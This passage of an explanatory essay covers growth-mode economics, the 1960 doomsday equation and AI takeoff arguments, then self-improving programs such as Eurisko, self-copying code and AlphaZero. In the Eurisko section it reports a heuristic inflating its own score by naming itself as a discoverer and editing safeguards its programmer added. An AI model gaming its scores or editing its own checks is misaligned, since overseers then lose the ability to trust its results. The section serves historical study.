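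Hanson's CES model can fit this early growth because its industrial transition is slow. In the model, the industrial mode has a weight of only 2% by 1650, but that is enough to make the world economy grow about four times as fast as it would under farming alone. However, it is hard to say what started the industrial era if it began to affect growth a century before the first cotton mills.

Garfinkel summarises one answer, from the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade raised English wages, especially through textile manufacturing, while coal remained unusually cheap. This gave employers an unusual incentive to buy machines that saved labour and burned fuel. Improving those machines brought more growth and more research, and the process eventually became self-sustaining. On this account, the feedback loop began in an economy that was already rich and depended on foreign markets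 and cheap coal.

### How long Britain kept its lead

Estimates published in 1982 by the economic historian Paul Bairoch show how far Britain got ahead. The figures are percentages of world manufacturing output, and the earliest are very rough.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | India and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | under 1 | 3 | 57 |
| 1800 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 53 |
| 1860 | 20 | 7 | 5 | 28 |
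| 1880 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| 1900 | 19 | 24 | 13 | 8 |
| 1913 | 14 | 32 | 15 | 5 |

Britain's rise was extraordinary for a country with only 1 or 2% of the world's people, but even at its peak it made less than a quarter of the world's manufactures. The United States had overtaken it by 1900, and Germany did so before the First World War. Britain never came close to outproducing everyone else combined, so its rise was not a local takeoff in the sense used in the AI debate.

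Britain lost its lead despite trying to keep its techniques at home. A law of 1719 penalised skilled workers who took their trades abroad, and from the 1770s Parliament banned the export of many textile machines. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and helped build spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Around 1800 Lieven Bauwens smuggled spinning machinery to Ghent, and the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill began building machines for wool merchants in what is now Belgium. The American merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills and had a power loom running in Massachusetts by 1814. Parliament lifted the restrictions on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

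The knowledge still took time to leak. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and Slater had a working version in America about twenty years later. Much of the knowledge lay in mechanics' skills and memories, so a rival needed to recruit people as well as obtain drawings. Copying also wasn't always worthwhile. If Allen is right, a manufacturer who paid low wages and lacked cheap coal had less reason to install British machines, even with full instructions.

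Hanson believes that the gains have spread more equally with each transition. The gains from industry did spread among Britain's industrial rivals within a few generations. But India and China's combined share of world manufacturing fell from more than half to less than a tenth, partly because factory cloth displaced handmade cloth. Britain also used its industrial and naval power to rule a large part of the world. Even a temporary lead over rivals could do lasting harm to people further behind.

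### What another era would imply about AI

Hanson's series is good evidence that the world's growth rate can change a lot. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that this alone justifies giving explosive growth some probability, even if we don't trust any particular model of the past. But the series doesn't show what would cause another speed-up.

Hanson separately argues that AI might transform growth as a whole if machines could do most human work and factories could produce them faster than people raise and train children. Human labour is needed almost everywhere, and about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Manufacturing, by contrast, produces less than a tenth of American output, so even a revolutionary way of making things would affect only a small part of the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the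 economist Charles Jones accepts that large gains are possible but expects delays, because production depends on many linked tasks and the slowest hold back the rest until machines can do nearly all of them.

If Hanson is right about how growth modes begin, the next mode should be visible as a small sector already growing at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Paul Christiano makes a similar point in the discussion with Garfinkel. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth once it made up a tenth of output, and about ten points one or two years after that.

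The amount of warning would depend on how abrupt the transition was. Suppose the new mode doubled every 16 days. If it took over as gradually as industry did in Hanson's model, its weight would rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. If it displaced the old economy as sharply as farming displaced foraging, the same rise would take about six weeks.

This pattern of faster eras doesn't require a simple seed. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson suggests that each growth mode starts only when the previous one has reached an "enabling scale". An AI-driven mode might depend on a world economy large enough to build chip factories and power stations, even if the program that set it off was short.

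It also doesn't require a local takeoff, since worldwide growth figures don't show how many companies produced the growth. Hanson doubted that a local takeoff would happen, and said only "a few" people thought a single machine might improve itself unnoticed for a week and then take over the world.

Britain's experience supports him only if copying speeds up as growth does. Slater's machines arrived about twenty years after Arkwright's patent, but the British economy then took fifty years or more to double, so a rival could be two decades late without being hopelessly far behind. If one project's capacity doubled every 16 days, the capacity of a rival following the same path six months later would be nearly 3,000 times smaller. The two would stay close only if leaks took days rather than years.

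## Growth as a single accelerating curve, and its predicted date of November 2026

Hanson's growth modes treat history as a few jumps between eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In a rival account, growth speeds up continuously because a larger population always grows faster than a smaller one, and farming and industry are only bumps on one long curve. Such a curve is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known calculation put that date at Friday 13 November 2026. The world actually had around 8.3 billion people that autumn, as DeGeurin reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

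### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the calculation in *Science* in November 1960. Most biological populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their numbers level off. The three researchers suspected that people were different because they can communicate and join forces against nature, and a bigger alliance might keep more of its members alive. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population size, and used historical population estimates to work out how steeply.

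They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and arrived at this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is almost inversely proportional to the time left before 2026.87, and it doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. In the growth equation, k is about 2. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%.

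At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained until the predicted date, and the formula gives a population of 2.8 billion. The real figure was roughly 3 billion, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). At the start of 2026, only 0.87 of a year remained, and the formula gives 205 billion, about 25 times the number of people alive. The other recorded figures below come from *News just in* (Hart, 2026).

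| Start of year | Formula, in billions | Recorded population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so its formula allowed the population to become infinite at any time from 2021 to 2032. Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke, looking near the middle of that range for a suitable date and finding a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The date was also his birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't really expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says he wanted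 people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did.

The margin of 5.5 years covers only the uncertainty in fitting the curve, not the possibility that the population would stop following it, which is what happened. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The later forecasts would have been more precise about the date but no better at showing whether the growth would continue.

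Extended backwards, the formula also gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. On this kind of curve, a population that starts a thousand times smaller takes about a thousand times longer to reach infinity. Growth is fast only near the end, so a small seed would spend nearly all its time growing too slowly for anyone to notice, unless its feedback loop ran much faster than the one behind human population growth.

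### How long the fit lasted

Demographers objected to the paper, partly because a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. Like Ord's generation time, this limit rules out an infinite population. But the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until the middle of 2025, so the objection applies only to the very end of the curve. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time.

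It lasted much longer than he expected. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway between the paper and the predicted date. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the population began to fall short of the formula around 1993.

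However, the growth rate had peaked long before that, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and had fallen by half by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). In 1968 the population was growing faster than the 1.7% the formula required. By 1993 the formula required about 2.9%, but the real rate had been falling for 25 years. The total stayed close to the curve because the fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead of the formula's prediction. Anyone who looked only at the total would have noticed the change 25 years late. The same mistake is possible with AI, where abilities could stay near an accelerating trend for some time after the acceleration had stopped.

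The curve failed because people had fewer children. According to Hart, women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion, which is ordinary exponential growth. Under the formula, the second doubling would have taken about 23 years.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is slightly unfair, because the paper said that stopping the growth would require roughly halving the birth rate, and it mentioned taxes on larger families as one possibility. But it described this as extraordinarily difficult, and the world then halved its birth rate within a lifetime. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, regards the failed prediction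 as a warning against extrapolating from exceptional times. Rocha thinks von Foerster would have agreed, because he studied systems that adapt and regulate themselves, whose behaviour is hard to predict from past data.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster's assumption that cooperation speeds up growth was vague about how. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism:

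1. Each person has roughly the same small chance of having a useful idea, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas.
2. Any number of people can use an idea at once. A better way to plant wheat helps a million farmers as readily as a thousand, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.
3. Better technology produces more food from the same land.
4. The extra food lets more children survive, until food per person has fallen back to the level people need to live on.
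5. The larger population has ideas faster, and the process repeats.

The hyperbola follows from these steps. Let A be the level of technology and N the population. Steps 1 and 2 make the growth rate of A equal to gN, where g is a constant. Suppose that food output is A√N, because land is limited and each extra worker adds less than the last. Food per person is then A/√N. Step 4 keeps this at the same level in the long run, so N has to rise in proportion to A². Population therefore grows at twice the rate of technology:

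dN/dt = 2gN²

This is the growth equation with k = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster had found. A different assumption about land would change the 2 in front of g but not the square on N. Kremer compared the prediction with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that over most of history the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population.

Step 1 is a strong assumption. In Henrich's model of cultural learning, the benefit of extra people rises only with the logarithm of their number, which is far too weak to produce Kremer's curve on its own. People may also waste effort by coming up with the same ideas. Collins reports in *More people, more ideas* that Kremer added this duplication to his model and still found that technology progressed roughly in proportion to population.

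Kremer also looked for a test that didn't depend on guesses about the Stone Age. About 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated several populations, which could then no longer share ideas. If he was right, the regions that started with more people should have progressed further. By 1500, just after Columbus's voyages restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his ranking of the others. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania. Kremer added tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, and found that across all five, the larger regions had more people per square kilometre.

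Five regions can be ranked in 120 orders, so a fully correct ranking is unlikely to be luck. But a larger region also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, and a wider range of climates. Those advantages could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The bottom of the ranking is also uncertain, because archaeologists disagree about how much technology the Tasmanians lost. The comparison supports the idea that large connected populations progress faster, but it can't establish whether progress is proportional to population, as an explosion in Kremer's model requires.

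### Adding chance to the curve

Plagues, wars and inventions make real history less smooth than a hyperbola. Roodman, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a model that includes such shocks. He used world product instead of population because he considered output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people each living on the equivalent of $400 a year.

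The equation sets the growth rate of world product equal to a constant times world product raised to a power B, with random shocks added at every moment. Each shock also affects later growth because it changes the size of the economy. B is k − 1 in the growth equation, so average growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is higher. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%.

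He then ran the model thousands of times. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had still not exploded by AD 5000. When the model starts from the actual world product of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That is more confidence than any real forecast deserves, because the figure, like von Foerster's margin, assumes that the equation will go on describing the economy.

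Roodman found signs that it may not. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and checked its prediction for the next. World product in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. He concludes that the nineteenth century broke with what came before. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

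A rough calculation shows that world product has recently grown more slowly than the curve implies. Without the random shocks, the time left before the curve reaches infinity is 1/(B × growth rate). For it to get there in 2047, 28 years after 2019, world product would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from that slower rate, the same curve would reach infinity in about 2069. The date would keep getting later if growth failed to speed up.

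In the technical paper behind the post, Roodman contrasts his model with a more conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He doesn't claim that his curve should replace that forecast, and he doubts that his long study of the subject gave him much insight into the future. He points out that innovations take time to spread, which is enough to keep output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow very rapidly or shrink.

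### One curve or several jumps

In a 2020 paper on whether economic history points toward a singularity, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether there was a single curve to explain. Figures for world population and output before modern times are mostly guesses. He argued that such poor data can't show whether growth sped up steadily or stayed roughly constant for long periods and jumped a few times. When he fitted population figures up to 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with plain exponential growth. He gave this result little weight too, because a good fit to unreliable data is weak evidence.

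Garfinkel thought the different ways foragers, farmers and industrial workers lived gave some reason to expect different growth rates. For example, farmers could accumulate draught animals and cleared fields, while foragers who kept moving could accumulate very little. He considered a few jumps in the growth rate at least about as plausible as a single noisy curve.

Paul Christiano replied with an argument that needs only two rough figures. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the time of Christ and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Four million people in 10,000 BC would have become more than 50 billion by the time of Christ, so growth must have been slower earlier on. But he admitted that the argument is sensitive to errors in the figures. If the economy only doubled in the first fifteen centuries AD, the same calculation gives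 a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much easier to believe.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that too much of the paper concerned whether B equals 1, the value Kremer had found. Any value above 0 still leads to infinity, though more slowly if it is below 1. He also argued that a claim such as "growth tended to be roughly proportional to output" can't be tested until someone specifies how the random errors behave, as his own model does. But he largely conceded the main point. His model had failed to predict nineteenth-century growth, and he agreed that growth may speed up in episodes, which may all be over.

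He added that growth in episodes would not rule out an explosion. Hanson's series of jumps leads to an economy that doubles in days or weeks, and if the pattern continued, another jump would follow within days and bring doublings in seconds. But that extrapolation depends on the same two speed-ups as Hanson's, and nobody in the exchange had an equation that would generate such jumps. Garfinkel's criticism seems right about the data. They support the claim that growth is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago, but they don't establish a law that predicts when it will next speed up.

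### The link that broke

One advantage of Kremer's mechanism over a fitted curve is that we can see where it stopped working. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and better farming mainly produced more people. In the twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, which caused the rapid population growth of the 1960s. Birth rates later fell too. Demographers call this shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

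The transition broke step 4, because people began to have fewer children instead of more as their societies became richer. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two thirds of the world's people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children each, about the number needed to replace their parents. According to Hart, the best estimates have world population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

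Ideas still raise output, and richer countries can still spend more on research, but higher output no longer leads to more people to do the research. Growth in this case ended well below any physical limit, while food was still becoming more plentiful, because parents changed what they did with their income. The previous two thousand years of growth had followed one pattern, with no sign of this change.

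### Workers that money can buy

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that AI could restore the loop. A rich economy can't buy more people, but it could buy more computers and run AI researchers on them. Their ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI researchers. An introduction on the SSC Podcast (2019) credits most of the good ideas in the essay to Christiano.

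Roodman gives an example of how quickly growth can accelerate when an economy can invest its output in everything that produces it. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over one generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input. Every input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

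Both the example and the AI version of the argument start with a complete economy. Like Hanson's growth modes, the argument therefore supports fast growth but not a small seed or a local takeoff.

The argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all the work that matters, including making more AI. In Robert Solow's standard model, economic growth never explodes because labour and technology grow at fixed rates set from outside. Roodman notes that any input that grows this way can hold back the whole system if it is important enough. Human judgment, electricity or slow experiments might each limit AI research in this way.

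For growth to accelerate, the number of AI researchers also has to rise faster than research gets harder. Suppose that a doubling of technology doubles output, and that AI researchers cost the same as before, so the economy can employ twice as many. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work, it will take three quarters of the time, and growth will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and growth will slow down. Cheaper AI researchers would make acceleration more likely, because the same output would buy more of them.

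The delays have to be short as well. A company can copy a trained program far faster than parents can raise a researcher, but the copies need computers to run on. If each round of the loop requires building new chip factories and power stations, AI could still make the economy grow much faster than it does today, but doublings would take years rather than days.

Finally, growth keeps accelerating only if somebody keeps reinvesting the gains. Parents who could afford more children decided not to have them, and that was enough to end two thousand years of acceleration. The owners of AI systems might prefer to spend their gains on something else, or governments might limit how much computing power they can build. Competition would encourage reinvestment, since any company or country that stopped buying AI researchers would risk falling behind.

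## Small programs set to grow: Eurisko, digital replicators and AlphaZero

The history of populations and economies is weak evidence about whether one small program could grow mostly through its own work. Researchers have tested this more directly with programs that start with little and are left to run. Eurisko, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, could change its own rules for making discoveries. The digital replicators of 2024 began as random bytes with no goal. AlphaZero, from 2017, began with the rules of a board game and could change only the weights of a neural network.

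### Heuristics that change heuristics

Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, after one of his earlier programs, AM, had stalled. AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to definitions in the programming language Lisp. For example, it could turn the definition of a set of sets into that of a list of lists by replacing one word. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose changes and judge the results. AM rediscovered arithmetic, but as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes stopped producing sensible ideas. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that AM had worked largely because short pieces of Lisp often happen to express useful mathematics.

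Lenat thought that AM needed new heuristics for the new fields it opened up, and the obvious way to get them was to let the heuristics work on one another. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, many of which ran to more than a page of code, and a blind change to a long program usually breaks it. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, such as a quick test of whether it might apply and a slower test of whether it really did. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce usable rules again. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, draws the lesson that the form of a representation must be closely tied to its meaning, so that a small change to the text of a rule makes a small, sensible change to what the rule does.

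Lenat describes one case in which Eurisko learned something about its own methods:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded.
2. Eurisko replaced an AND with an OR in H12's quick test, which made the test easier to pass.
3. The new version passed the quick test much more often but turned out to be relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it.
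4. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, and kept records of how well they worked. One that survived was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

This counts as self-improvement because the surviving rule made later searches for heuristics less wasteful. But the gain was very small, and a programmer could have written the rule by hand.

### The Traveller tournaments

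Eurisko's most famous success was in the wargame Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the better fleet usually wins regardless of tactics. Lenat entered the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had ever played the game.

He added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand to describe the game, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, much like those most other players brought. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into design rules, which guided its next changes.

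The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle it faced about twenty very large ships. The first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and after four exchanges the count was 46 to 1. Several opponents resigned early. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. It had kept a general rule from the first year, that the best design is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

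Lenat had a large part in these wins. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours on the fleets, and every 12 hours or so, roughly a hundred times in all, he went through its output, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone, though Eurisko had come up with all the innovative designs.

Many of those designs exploited quirks in the rules. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design. Eurisko had become very good at one game but not much better at making discoveries in general.

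### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko's results in other fields were more modest. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. But it spent about ten times as long on chips as on fleets, and only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

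The part of the project closest to the seed hypothesis failed. Lenat had stored Eurisko's main control procedure in a form that Eurisko could edit, hoping the program would improve it. Its edits always introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed partly to its limited knowledge of programming. Eurisko had a little more success with smaller pieces of its code. It found that a fast test of equality could sometimes replace a slower one, and tried the substitution in many places. Most of these changes caused errors, but a few made the program faster.

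Eurisko also had trouble measuring its own success. Each heuristic had a score for its past usefulness, and one new rule's score quickly rose almost to the maximum of 1,000. Lenat eventually found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he added, so he finally had to stop them from changing a small part of the program. Complete freedom to rewrite itself made Eurisko worse at improving, because its heuristics could raise their scores without discovering anything useful.

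In 1983 Lenat thought that finding a suitable representation mattered even more than finding new heuristics. He concluded only later that Eurisko had mainly lacked knowledge, and Hanson cited that conclusion in the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight instead. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views were closer than they seem, since insight is also a kind of knowledge.

We can't tell from Eurisko which of them was right, because nobody ran it again with much more knowledge. For decades, nobody could properly check Lenat's account. The 2009 blog post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* complained that he had never released the source code and that an introductory paper left programmers mystified about how the program worked. The code turned up in public archives only in 2023.

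### Copiers from random bytes

Eurisko's heuristics contained years of expert work, so it wasn't an especially simple seed. Self-copying programs can be far simpler. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes two early examples. The biologist Thomas Ray put a handwritten self-copying program into a simulated computer called Tierra. Its mutated descendants competed for memory and processor time, and some became parasites. The computer scientist John Koza found that random search could produce self-copying programs without a handwritten ancestor.

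Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, investigated whether such programs would also appear if random programs simply ran on one another. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move a pointer, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or start or end a loop.
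2. They joined two randomly chosen programs end to end and ran them as one. The instructions and the data shared the same memory, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner.
3. They separated the two halves, put them back, and repeated the process with other pairs. A round of these encounters was called an epoch.
4. They also changed a few bytes at random, but never rewarded a program for doing anything.

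In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. The team detected takeovers by compressing the whole population, since many copies of the same program compress well. In another set of runs, without random mutations, takeovers happened about half the time. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover in the first 128 epochs. The team concluded that self-copiers came mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another, rather than from mutations or a lucky start.

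A later experiment weakened this conclusion. The compression test could detect a self-copier only after it had spread, so it couldn't distinguish finding one from taking over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested programs one at a time and counted how many they had to examine before finding the first self-copier:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
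| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 as likely as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, which makes it easier to line up the original with the space for its copy. With this small hint, random guessing needed only about a fiftieth as many programs to find a self-copier as letting programs interact did. Programs still had to interact for a self-copier to spread, but interaction was not an unusually powerful way of finding one. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could build on earlier combinations of copied code. Self-copiers still appeared, so finding them didn't depend on gradually assembling more complicated parts, but they did not take over.

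Whether self-copiers emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Neither version of SUBLEQ produced any self-copiers by itself after billions of executions, although handwritten ones spread easily. The main experiment's language had a ready-made copying instruction, which made a first replicator much more likely than in Yudkowsky's account of the origin of life.

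When any two programs can meet, a successful self-copier spreads exponentially, so the number of steps it needs to fill half the population is proportional to the logarithm of the population's size. When the team placed programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours, self-copiers spread more slowly, as a moving front, like farming across Europe. The same sort of program could therefore have k = 1 in the growth equation if it could reach all the others, or k = 0.5 if it could reach only its neighbours.

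Growth ended when the self-copying programs filled the available memory, though they sometimes kept changing after that. On a simulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor, programs that used a roundabout copying method gave way to sturdier ones that could copy whole blocks of memory. Some versions coexisted in a kind of ecosystem. In one Forth experiment, the replicators stayed broadly similar, and very short ones hardly changed. The improvements were in copying, and the experiments did not produce general problem-solvers or programs that designed better programs.

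Agüera y Arcas and colleagues left open how much complexity could arise and whether people could guide it towards useful functions. Complexity might stop growing early because, if a few bytes are enough to copy a program, extra abilities help only when they bring more space or processing time. The digital replicators started very simply and often grew quickly, but intelligence gave them no advantage in their environment.

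### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero had a goal and an exact measure of success. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how this DeepMind program learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without studying human games. It started with random numbers in its neural network, so its first moves were close to random. The loop has five steps:

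1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1.
2. A tree search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely explored. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. AlphaZero uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z.
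4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

Step 4 does this by reducing the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third penalises large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

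The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network could choose without it. Training transfers some of that advantage to the network, so the next search starts with better estimates. Even when every early estimate is worthless, finished games have correct results. The network can learn to recognise positions near the end, then use them to judge earlier ones.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game:

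| Game | Training time | Games played against itself | Time to pass an earlier champion | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

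Traditional chess programs relied on decades of human refinements. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. AlphaZero could learn either chess or shogi with essentially the same settings, even though shogi has about 10^71 possible positions and chess about 10^47.

AlphaZero's short training times involved an enormous amount of computing. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) to play the games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. Playing the chess games alone took 45,000 chip-hours, or more than five years on one chip. AlphaZero started with little knowledge of the game, but it had large computing resources and a network, search and training procedure designed by people.

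AlphaZero's few hours of rapid growth did not give DeepMind a lasting lead, even in computer chess. Volunteers used the published description of the method to build an open-source version for chess, Leela Chess Zero, and Stockfish's developers added their own neural network in 2020.

### Why it went so far, and why it levelled off

AlphaZero could practise in a perfect simulator, because the rules of chess determine the position after every move. It could play millions of games without waiting for an experiment or asking an expert. Playing itself also gave it an opponent that improved at the same pace. Most importantly, it was scored on the actual goal, which was winning. Eurisko's heuristics could get credit for work they hadn't done, but AlphaZero could improve its result only by reaching a position that was a win or a draw under the rules.

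Lenat had already identified the limit of this kind of learning. He wrote that a program exploring a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but never Einstein's. Similarly, AlphaZero could discover what follows from the rules of chess, but it could not learn medicine or chip design by playing chess.

AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply at first and then nearly flattened in the second half of training. One likely reason is that chess has a ceiling, so AlphaZero had less left to learn as it improved. Chess players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player can beat a strong opponent only when the opponent makes a serious mistake.

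The rating scale exaggerates the flattening because, as Silver and colleagues note, draws compress the differences between players. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish in chess, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 91% against Elmo in shogi, a lead of about 400. The network's fixed size and the reduced learning rate late in training may also have slowed AlphaZero's progress, but the experiment didn't separate these causes. DeepMind had eventually trained earlier Go programs for a hundred times as long, and didn't do the same with AlphaZero.

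### Self-play for language models

Extending self-play beyond board games requires a supply of problems and a way to check the answers. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025, uses computer code for both. One language model sets programming puzzles and tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer runs the code to check the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves, and the largest reward for one that it solves only occasionally.

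A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) gained about 10 percentage points on average across tests of coding and mathematics. It improved at mathematics even though all the puzzles it made for itself were about code. Larger starting models improved more, with a gain of about 6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13 for one with 14 billion.

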